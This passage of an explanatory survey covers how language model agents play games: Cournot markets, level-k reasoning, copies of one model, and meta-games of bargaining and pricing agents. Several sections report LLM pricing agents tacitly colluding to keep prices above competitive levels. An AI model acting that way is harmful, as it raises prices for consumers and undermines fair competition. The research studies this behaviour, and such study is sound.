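| One answer, reasoning step by step | 0.500 | 0.355 |
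| Self-reflection | 0.477 | 0.348 |
| Debate | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Reasoning about the other players | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Fictitious play without summaries | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Fictitious play | 0.533 | 0.421 |

Fictitious play scored only slightly higher than reasoning about the other players on strength, but led by more on robustness. Summaries helped on average, but not in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the version that responded only to the latest strategy scored 0.899 on strength and 0.469 on robustness, against 0.500 and 0.125 for the full method. Shen and colleagues explain that the latest-strategy version quickly settled on always defecting, which no other player can exploit.

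These scores don't show that the strategies approach an equilibrium. The attacker is an LLM that plays only four matches per revision, and for most methods its later revisions did no further damage, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. A better attacker might find more weaknesses. A summary also differs from a true average. If a player bid high in half the rounds and low in the other half, fictitious play requires responding to an opponent who bids high or low with equal probability, but an LLM might summarize the bids as "bid moderately". Shen and colleagues leave open how fast the method converges and which equilibrium it would select.

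### Settling on cooperation

In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and a larger total lowers the price. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents played a two-firm version where firm $i$ produces $x_i$ and earns $x_i(15 - x_1 - x_2)$. The table shows the main outcomes.

| Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | |
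| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | One-shot equilibrium |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 | Highest joint profit |
| 5.625 | 3.75 | 31.6 | 21.1 | Firm 1 cheats |

Whether the agents reached an equilibrium depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximize only the current round's profit converged to the one-shot equilibrium. Agents told to maximize total profit over many rounds changed their quantities slowly, and the outcome depended on their starting quantities. They cooperated when the prompt also explained that cooperation would benefit everyone. In one run, both agents started at a quantity of 5, one cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, and both were at 3.75 by the fifth.

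Yao and colleagues also tested a game in which agents bid for shares of a resource. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 in the one-shot equilibrium and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and earn 0.9 each. The prompt for this game included an explanation of the benefit of lower bids, a suggestion to bid low as a signal, and the instruction "If they exploit you, punish them by bidding high in the next round." Agents that cooperate or retaliate under such a prompt are partly following instructions.

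This cooperation can be an equilibrium if the firms don't know when the game will end. Suppose both firms produce 3.75 and return to 5 for good if either cheats. A firm that cheats earns 3.5 more in that round and 3.1 less in every later round, so cooperation holds if the chance of another round is at least 9/17, or about 53%. But these agents knew how many rounds they would play, so the unravelling argument applies, and producing 5 in every round is the only equilibrium with credible threats.

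The agents stopped cooperating only near the end. In one run, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in the second-to-last round, and in the last round an agent played 5.25, the best response to 4.5. When the researchers forced one firm to cheat by producing 5.625, the other produced 5, which is more than its best response of about 4.7. It may have accepted a slightly lower profit to hurt the cheat, or it may simply have gone back to the one-shot equilibrium quantity, which is also 5. After the cheat cut its output to 2.5, the other firm returned to 3.75.

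From the agents' reasoning, Yao and colleagues conclude that fairness drives the cooperation. They model each agent as maximizing

$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i \sum_{j \ne i} \pi_j - \frac{\gamma_i}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

where $\pi_i$ is its own profit, $\theta_i$ is the weight it gives to others' profits and $\gamma_i$ is its dislike of unequal quantities. The model is too flexible to prove much, because a single choice can't determine two weights. An agent that produces 4 against 5 fits $\theta$ = 0.4 with $\gamma$ = 0, but also $\theta$ = 0.6 with $\gamma$ = 1.

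Agents in larger groups played erratically when they saw only the group's total output, even though they could compute their own profits from it. The reason could be a concern for fairness, or that agents can't tell from a total who cheated.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found something similar with agents that were given no hint about cooperation. Their agents ran on GPT-4, a much older model, and chose both an output and an investment that lowered costs. They had to infer how the market worked from past prices and profits. GPT-4 reached the one-shot equilibrium in all three runs against a firm that always played it, and in all three against a firm that best-responded to the previous round. But when two GPT-4 agents played each other, they cut output to as little as half the equilibrium level. Across nine runs, the average price over the last 50 rounds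 ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium price.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that this is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, rather than poor optimization. The agents invested close to the optimal amount, and from every position they reached, best responses by both firms would have led back to the equilibrium in about three steps on average. That shows a best responder could have returned to the equilibrium, but not that the agents deliberately stayed away from it. A better test is to force one firm to cheat, as Yao and colleagues did, and see whether the other retaliates. Without a threat of retaliation, each firm would gain by producing more, and the low output would not be an equilibrium of the repeated game either.

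With five firms, prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The smallest firm, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium amount and earned more than twice its equilibrium profit while the others held back. When the researchers replaced the two largest firms with best responders, prices fell almost to the equilibrium level. (Whether a firm would want to use such an agent is a separate question, about the meta-game between pricing agents.)

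### Adding noise to select an equilibrium

Agents that work together on a task have a different problem, because several equilibria may suit them equally well. One agent may expect to divide up the work while another expects to debate it, and each convention works only if both follow it. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that LLM teams are often unstable because nothing selects one of these conventions. They prove that if agents keep switching between conventions, their regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

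Their remedy rewards each agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. An agent maximizes its payoff plus τ times the entropy of its strategy, where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across its actions. This produces a quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. If τ is large enough compared with how strongly the agents' choices affect each other, only one equilibrium remains.

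A small example shows how this works. Two agents earn 2 each if both choose plan A, 1 each if both choose plan B, and nothing otherwise. Both A and both B are equilibria. With the entropy reward, an agent whose partner chooses A with probability $q$ should choose A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3q-1)/\tau}}.$$

When τ is above 0.75, there is only one equilibrium. At τ = 0.8, each agent chooses A, the better plan, about 89% of the time and earns 1.6 on average instead of 2. If the two plans were equally good, a τ large enough to leave one equilibrium would make both agents choose at random, and they would match only half the time.

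The result is also not an exact Nash equilibrium of the original game. With $n$ actions, an agent could still gain up to $\tau \ln n$ by dropping the randomness. In the example, that limit is 0.55 and the actual gain is 0.18.

Xie and colleagues tested two versions of their method. One learns how to adjust the prompts of fixed models, and it raised accuracy on reasoning and planning tasks by an average of 4.3 percentage points over comparable methods. The other fine-tunes the models and gained 8.5 points. Neither result measures how close the agents came to an equilibrium. The researchers say their condition for a unique equilibrium may be too strict for systems of this size, and they use it mainly as a guide to design. The method needs someone who can set τ for every agent, which is realistic when the agents have a single owner but not when they belong to competing firms.

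## Biases in how models play, and what changes between copies of one model

Analysts sometimes let LLM agents play a game and treat the result as a forecast of its equilibrium. The forecast can fail because the models misjudge their opponents, judge them correctly but still choose badly, or react to details that don't affect the incentives. Having one model play every role is also a problem, because a Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose independently.

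### From beliefs to actions

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tries to separate bad beliefs from bad choices by testing three open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest of its three games, the model chose between two actions with random payoffs, against an opponent who played each action with a fixed but unknown probability. The other two games were a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to three players and 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to blend in.

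The researchers compared each LLM's choices with two measures of its beliefs. They asked the LLM for its stated belief. To measure its internal belief, they trained a probe, a simple linear model, to predict the hidden fact from the LLM's internal activity just before it answered. They told the LLM to reply with only an action, so it couldn't reason in writing first.

In four of five comparisons, the internal beliefs read by probes were more accurate than the beliefs the LLMs stated. These comparisons favour the probes, which were trained on many games with known answers. But the probes did detect something the LLMs had computed, because a linear model trained on the raw payoffs and moves did little better than chance at predicting the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type.

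The models lost more by responding poorly to their beliefs than by holding inaccurate ones. In about 95% of the two-action games, a best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. This percentage overstates the problem, since a model that gives the worse action even a 1% probability counts as earning less. Still, the average loss was large. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34, about the same as a player who picks the better action two times in three. Best responses to its internal beliefs would have closed 96% of the gap between 34 and 100. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their own play.

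In many of these games, a player could choose well without predicting the opponent's move. Half of all two-action games with random payoffs give a player one action that is better than the other whatever the opponent does. A player who always found that action, and guessed in the other games, would score above 50, so Llama probably missed many easy choices.

One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response, even if the internal belief clearly favoured B. The preference followed the letter rather than the order of the options. Adding the internal belief to the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

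Llama's internal beliefs also moved by about the right amount in early rounds but too little later in the game. If one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time, the correct update after each A is to double the odds in favour of the first type. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen by more than half. Kang's convergence theorem assumes correct updates, so this failure matters for long games.

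Newer models seem to do better. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed with two actions but reopened with three.

An analyst can avoid much of the loss by asking a model for its beliefs and computing the best response in code. Averaging over shuffled labels helps less, because the average can look like a mixed strategy even if the equilibrium is pure.

### Payoff scale, language and story

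Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change any best response, so it doesn't change the equilibria either. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested whether it changes how models play, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, which newer models have long since surpassed.

The models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received a penalty of 10. The researchers multiplied all penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and ran the game in English and Vietnamese, with neutral names for the actions.

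GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. It seems to have tried to maximize its penalties when they were smallest and the prompt was in Vietnamese, so part of its apparent sensitivity to scale may come from misreading. Models with low penalties in English tended to have high ones in Vietnamese. GPT-4o and Mistral Large defected heavily in Vietnamese even when the prompt gave both players a cooperative personality.

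Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game in which each of three agents could keep 10 tokens or put them in a pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and split it equally. Even at 2.9, a contribution of 10 returned 9.67 to the contributor, so keeping the tokens was always the better choice in a single round. The models contributed more when the multiplier was higher, and their contributions fell over the ten rounds, faster in Vietnamese than in English. These results are averages of only six to ten runs per model.

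The persona or story in a prompt also affects how models play. Under a selfish persona, the three models contributed at most about 2% of the time. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o reasoned more strategically when the prompt gave it female traits than male ones. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), small Qwen 2.5 models contributed more under a competitive story than under a cooperative one, while larger models contributed less.

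An analyst can easily test a forecast by rescaling or translating the game, which shouldn't change the forecast if the game has a single equilibrium. If a model defects 90% of the time in one version and 50% in another, at least one of those rates is 20 percentage points or more from the equilibrium.

### Level-k play and quantal response

Behavioural economists describe departures from equilibrium in two main ways. One is to assume that players stop reasoning too early. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and for k ≥ 1, a level-k player best-responds to a level-(k − 1) player.

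In the pennies game from the first section, suppose a level-0 player picks each action with equal probability. A level-1 Row player then picks Top, which earns 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for Bottom. A level-2 Column player responds with Right, a level-3 Row player with Bottom, a level-4 Column player with Left, and a level-5 Row player with Top again. The choices keep cycling at higher levels because the game's only equilibrium is mixed.

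The other approach assumes that players make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes are expensive. In logit quantal response, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\sigma_i(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i(a,\,\sigma_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u_i(b,\,\sigma_{-i})}}.$$

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses this way against the others' actual probabilities. With $p$ as the probability of Top and $q$ as the probability of Left, the pennies game gives

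$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(4q-1)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-2p)}}.$$

| | Top | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 66% | 42% |
| β = 5 | 60% | 27% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 25% |

Noise therefore makes Row favour the action with the big prize, as people and language models do. But noise can't explain how strongly the models favour it, and level-1 play fits their choices better. When the prize is eight times the base, no shared value of β makes Row choose Top more than about 85% of the time, but the six models that Foster tested chose it in at least 95% of replies.

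Payoffs enter the formula only through β times $u$, so multiplying payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Higher stakes should therefore make choices less random, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma means more defection. Mistral Large changed in that direction and GPT-4o in the opposite one. The prediction applies only loosely to these results because the models played repeated games.

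Jia and colleagues combined the two approaches. In their model, levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and a level-k player has a precision of γ times k, so deeper thinkers are also less noisy. They fitted τ and γ to 22 models from 2024 and early 2025, separately for each game. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reached the highest levels in most games but not all. Asking models to reason step by step raised the fitted level for only some of them.

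### How deep the models reason, and whether they adjust

In the pennies game, an observer can't tell a level-1 Row player from a level-5 one, because both choose Top. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) introduces four games in which each level, up to level 9 or 10, has its own action.

In one game, two players each request a number from 50 to 70 and receive what they request. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70. A level-1 player asks for 68 and expects 92 with the bonus, a level-2 player asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In a five-player version on a ring, the sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so a model can't get every level right by always subtracting the same number.

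The researchers either told the models the opponent's level or gave them 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose the action that counts as correct.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, told the level | All four, inferring it from moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
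| Ring game | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |

When told the level, the models could reason far more steps ahead than the one or two that people usually manage. Sonnet computed each best response correctly but stopped one step short at deeper levels. This error began where the prompts switched from describing the opponent in words to giving a level number, so Sonnet may simply count levels differently.

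The scoring, rather than a failure to adapt, probably explains much of the poor performance in the last column. The past moves were noisy because they came from a quantal response formula, and the amount of noise differed by game. In the request game, a level-1 opponent picks 68 about 96% of the time. In the Nash demand game, two players make demands from 1 to 20 and get them if the total is at most 20. Otherwise, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A level-1 opponent in this game demands 19 only about 41% of the time and often demands 18, 17 or less.

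The test accepts only 18, the best response to 19. But against that noisy opponent, a demand of 18 earns about 6 on average and a demand of 15 earns about 10.5, so the test marks the better choice as wrong. The same thing happens in the request game against a level-9 opponent. The models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back on the level-0 default. However, asking for 70 guarantees 70, while the 50 that the test counts as correct earns about 68 against that opponent's noisy play.

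Teo tested whether models from the older Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, change their play over time. Four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each had 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player. When people play this game, their contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size and didn't drop in the last round, even when the prompt announced it. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it reacted to whether there was a fixed end but not to how close it was. The later Gemini models did react to a known ending when they played as firms in the Cournot experiments, raising their output in the last rounds.

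In the beauty contest, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32B model nearly always answered 44.4. That is exactly two steps of reasoning if a level-0 player guesses 100, but less than one step if that player guesses 50. The level an analyst assigns to a model thus depends on an assumed level-0 guess that nobody observes.

A forecast from level-k players gives the outcome of a few steps of reasoning. This outcome may be close to equilibrium in games like the beauty contest, where each step moves towards the equilibrium at zero. In the request game, the best response to 50 is 70, so the steps cycle, and a model that reasons through more steps is no closer to equilibrium than one that reasons through fewer.

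### Allowing for correlated choices

Quantal response equilibrium still treats players' choices as independent. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) drop this assumption. They start from a correlated equilibrium, with ρ as the mediator's distribution, and then allow small gains from disobeying:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \rho(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(\tilde a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big] \le \gamma_{i,a_i} \quad \text{for every alternative } \tilde a_i.$$

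The left side is player $i$'s gain from playing $\tilde a_i$ whenever the mediator recommends $a_i$, weighted by how often that happens. Many distributions satisfy these limits, so the model selects the one with the most entropy, which is the closest to uniform. The result is a correlated equilibrium when every γ is zero and uniform play when the γ values are large enough.

The researchers fitted this model to people's play in 12 two-player games from an earlier experiment, and to 201,600 one-shot decisions by six GPT-5 models in the same games. The table shows the average mismatch (KL divergence) between fitted and observed play, where zero is a perfect fit.

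| Players | Correlated version | Logit version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People against people | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| GPT against GPT | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People against GPT | 0.100 | 0.089 |

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the separate frequencies of people and GPT models instead of observing actual games. This makes the choices independent by construction, which favors the logit version. The correlated version also fitted better on average in six of seven games with more actions and for all 56 combinations of models in a three-player game.

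The correlated version's advantage on GPT play is weak evidence that the models' choices were correlated. The models made one-shot decisions, so with the prompt fixed there is little reason for one model's choice to depend on the other's. The correlated version also has four adjustable limits in a two-action game, where a joint distribution has only three free probabilities, and the researchers tested the fit on the same data they had used to set those limits. A bigger concern is that both versions fit GPT play far worse than human play.

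### When the opponent is a copy

The test for a Nash equilibrium changes one player's strategy while holding the others fixed. This test suits copies of one model poorly, because a new model version or a reworded prompt usually changes every copy's strategy at once. For given prompts, however, separate calls sample their answers independently, so the copies' choices are correlated only when their prompts vary together.

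Suppose a model always picks the first-listed action, and two copies of it play ordinary matching pennies. If both copies see the same order in each round, their choices always match, so the copy that wins on a match wins every round, as with the Llama copies that alternated in step. Shuffling the order separately for each copy removes this correlation.

Copies might also do better than equilibrium by reasoning about each other. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. A player who knows the opponent thinks the same way expects the opponent to make the same choice. In the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator loses 5. If the choices match with probability $m$, cooperating earns $3m - 5(1-m)$ on average and defecting earns $5(1-m)$. Cooperating is better when $m$ is above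 10/13, or about 77%.

This calculation treats a player's own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. Many decision theorists reject it, because cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Mutual cooperation also isn't a correlated equilibrium, because if a mediator told both players to cooperate, either one could earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the other obeyed.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in one-shot games against copies of themselves, without communication. The prompt explained that the other player was the same model but told each player to maximize its own reward. The players gave probabilities for their actions, from which the researchers calculated the expected joint payoff $a$ and the score

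$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N. \end{cases}$$

$N$ is the joint payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium, $O$ is the highest joint payoff in the table, and $W$ is the lowest. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 at the equilibrium.

A positive score can mean either that the models left equilibrium or that they selected an equilibrium with a higher joint payoff. In Bach or Stravinsky, the mixed equilibrium has a joint payoff of 2.4. If both players go to the Bach concert, the joint payoff is 5 and the score is 1, but this is also a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any score above zero is a departure from equilibrium.

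Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible score in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four types and 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and Bach or Stravinsky. The other 11 models, all open and with at most 14 billion parameters, generally did well where copies benefit from choosing the same action. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, for example, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the public goods game and the stag hunt, where joint cooperation gives the highest payoff but is risky. Where the players had to choose different actions, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 2 9B all scored below −0.5.

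The prompts addressed the two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna as Player 1 and Player 2, and the copies probably used those numbers to choose different actions, although Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical copies had nothing to tell them apart. Two copies that use the same probabilities over two actions choose different actions at most half the time, which is no better than the mixed equilibrium. Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, which requires the copies to use different probabilities.

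The experiment also lacks a comparison in which the model believes it faces a different model. Many LLMs cooperate for other reasons, such as fairness, so a high score in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't prove superrational reasoning.

In team games, four to six copies formed two teams. When each player had two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and the small Gemma 4 e4B did best. DeepSeek scored 0.59 in a game where each team needed enough members to choose the same action. The other models mostly scored below equilibrium in three of the six types of game. When each player had three actions, the highest score was 0.24, and nearly all the others were below zero.

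The researchers attribute this to a larger team having more ways to divide itself. Three members can split between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten ways. This fits their finding that two-player scores didn't fall as the number of actions rose from two to ten. The researchers ran each team game only eight or nine times and left out Gemini and GPT because of the cost, so it is unknown whether frontier models fail in the same way.

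An analyst who wants to predict how separate companies or people will behave shouldn't rely on copies of one model. The copies may cooperate when strangers wouldn't, or get in each other's way by making the same choice when strangers would choose differently. Using a different model for each player reduces the problem, although models with similar training may still share biases.

### When a few models guide many people

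Copies can also meet without anyone planning it, for example when two negotiators ask the same chatbot for advice. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case mathematically. In its model, a few providers each advise a share of a large population, people meet at random to play a game, and everyone follows the advice. Each provider tries to maximize its clients' total earnings, so the providers are effectively the players.

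If each provider advises only one side, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. Sharing a model matters when one provider may advise both sides of the same encounter.

Suppose a large provider advises 90% of the players in each role of a Prisoner's Dilemma and a small one advises 10%. Mutual cooperation gives each player −2, mutual defection gives −4, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −5. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other and average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3, compared with −4 if they all defected. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

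Being a large provider is a disadvantage in this game, but it helps in others. When three players share a prize for choosing with the majority, the larger provider's clients earn more. In a third game, where a prize goes to groups of exactly four, a medium-sized provider does best.

The result depends on clients following the provider's advice. A client of the large provider who defected against that advice would get −0.4 instead of −2.3. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always follow advice, and they present their model as a possible future rather than a description of current chatbots. Today's chatbots are mostly meant to help the individual user, and a provider with that aim would advise defection.

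In the repeated version, the providers can sustain, at least approximately, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it to. This is difficult because they see how the population behaves but not whose clients caused a change. In the proof, the providers take turns under review, and the one under review occasionally gives unusual advice at times the others can't predict. If another provider cheats at the same moment, the combined change is larger than the provider under review could have caused alone. This clears the provider under review, and the review moves on. If the provider under review departs from the plan too often, the others punish it.

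In the 90/10 example, the payoff table has a single equilibrium, in which everyone defects, but 90% of the population cooperates. To predict play correctly, an analyst needs to know not only the payoffs but also each provider's share and objective, and whether its clients follow its advice.

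## Payoff tables in which each strategy is a language model agent

A company that uses an LLM to negotiate chooses a model and a prompt, and the resulting agent makes the individual offers. If the other side does the same, the two companies are playing a meta-game, in which each strategy is an agent. Researchers estimate the game's payoffs by simulation, as in any empirical game, and its equilibrium predicts which agents the companies will deploy.

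Suppose two companies have to divide $10, and each can deploy one of two agents:

| | Flexible | Stubborn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Stubborn | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, each company deploys Flexible with probability 40% and Stubborn with probability 60%. Each agent then earns $3.20 on average (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 for Flexible and 0.4 × 8 for Stubborn). This equilibrium can also describe a large population of companies, 40% of which use Flexible. In the other two equilibria, one company always deploys Stubborn and the other always deploys Flexible. An agent survives in an equilibrium if its probability is above zero.

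### Bargaining agents

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues built a meta-game for negotiations over a set of items that each side values differently. The strategies were nine LLM variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple heuristics. The researchers call them meta-strategies because an LLM agent reads a description of the scenario before choosing how to negotiate, so the same agent may bargain hard in one scenario and concede in another.

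The researchers estimated the payoff table, found its equilibria, and judged the agents at those equilibria by welfare, envy-freeness and regret. Welfare is the total value that both sides receive, and a division is envy-free if neither side would rather have the other's share. Suppose Ann values a lamp at 6 and a rug at 4, while Ben values them at 3 and 7. Giving Ann the lamp and Ben the rug gives a welfare of 13 and no envy. Swapping the items gives a welfare of 7, and each envies the other.

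Regret has a different meaning here than in repeated play. If σ* is the equilibrium mix of agents, the regret of agent $a$ is

$$u(\sigma^*, \sigma^*) - u(a, \sigma^*),$$

which is how much a company would lose by deploying $a$ when everyone else follows the mix. Every surviving agent has a regret of zero.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, both now old models, offered the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the least exploitable. A rigid heuristic called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Those weaknesses might not have appeared in a table made up only of accommodating LLMs.

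Smithline and colleagues also varied the amount of strategic guidance in the prompt and found that more guidance reduced blatant mistakes. The prompt is part of the agent, so the same model with a different prompt is a new strategy and needs its own row and column.

### Pricing agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) ask whether companies would choose pricing agents that keep prices high. Two sellers with equal costs set prices simultaneously in each round. Each earns 0.22 per round if both charge the competitive price, which is the one-round equilibrium, and 0.34 if both charge the monopoly price.

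A strategy in this meta-game combines an initial policy from earlier training with a rule for adapting that policy during play. An LLM's initial policy comes from a record of practice games placed in its prompt, and its adaptation rule comes from an optional strategy hint. One hint is to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. Another, called the "robust" hint below, is to use a strategy that earns well even against a rival who has learned to best-respond.

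The researchers tested six versions of GPT-5 mini in 50-round games with four possible prices. Each row of the table shows what one agent earned per round against each opponent, averaged over 40 games.

| Agent | Hint | Practice opponent | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | vs F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Predict rival | Tit-for-tat | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
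| B | None | Cooperative Q-learner | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| C | Predict rival | The same LLM | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| D | Robust | Cooperative Q-learner | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| E | Robust | The same LLM | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| F | None | None | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last move. A Q-learner learns by trial and error how much each price earns in the long run. This one had learned to cooperate in a way that a best-responding rival would also accept.

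Agents A and B are best responses to each other, so it is an equilibrium for one company to deploy A and the other B. Each then earns 0.31, which is 75% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. Two copies of A or two copies of B also earn well above the competitive profit. C profits from A's attempts to cooperate, earning 0.29 while A earns 0.26. Most other pairs earn close to the competitive profit.

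In another equilibrium, both companies use a mix of 44% A and 56% B, and each earns about 0.303. Against that mix, F earns 0.44 × 0.25 + 0.56 × 0.24 = 0.244, so its regret is about 0.059. F can take advantage of A's high prices, but a company earns more by cooperating with A.

Agents B and F use the same model and get no hint, so the only difference is that B has a record of practice games. Two copies of B earn 0.30 each, and two copies of F earn 0.23 each. A company could therefore end up with a collusive agent because of the history it supplies, even if it didn't ask for a collusive agent. The prompt template wasn't entirely neutral, though, since it discouraged constant undercutting and mentioned price wars.

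Competition is also a stable outcome in this table. Against F, no agent earns more than 0.23, which is also what F earns against itself. If both companies deploy F, neither can gain as much as 0.01 by switching. But the companies can easily leave this outcome. One can switch from F to A and lose almost no profit, and the other can then raise its profit from 0.25 to 0.31 by switching to B.

### Rules that make cooperation stable

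In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked under which rules companies' choices of agents would lead to cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and told each to maximize its own points. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

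They compared the plain games with four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players may let a mediator choose for them. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
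- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, the LLMs proposed the terms and voted on them.

A simple mediator can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players delegate to the mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. When the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. When the other player acts alone, delegating earns the same as defecting, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

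A contract can require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2. A player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues predicted which models people would choose by starting with equal shares of all six and running 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, a process in which models with above-average payoffs gain share. The table shows average payoffs over the four games, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

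| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

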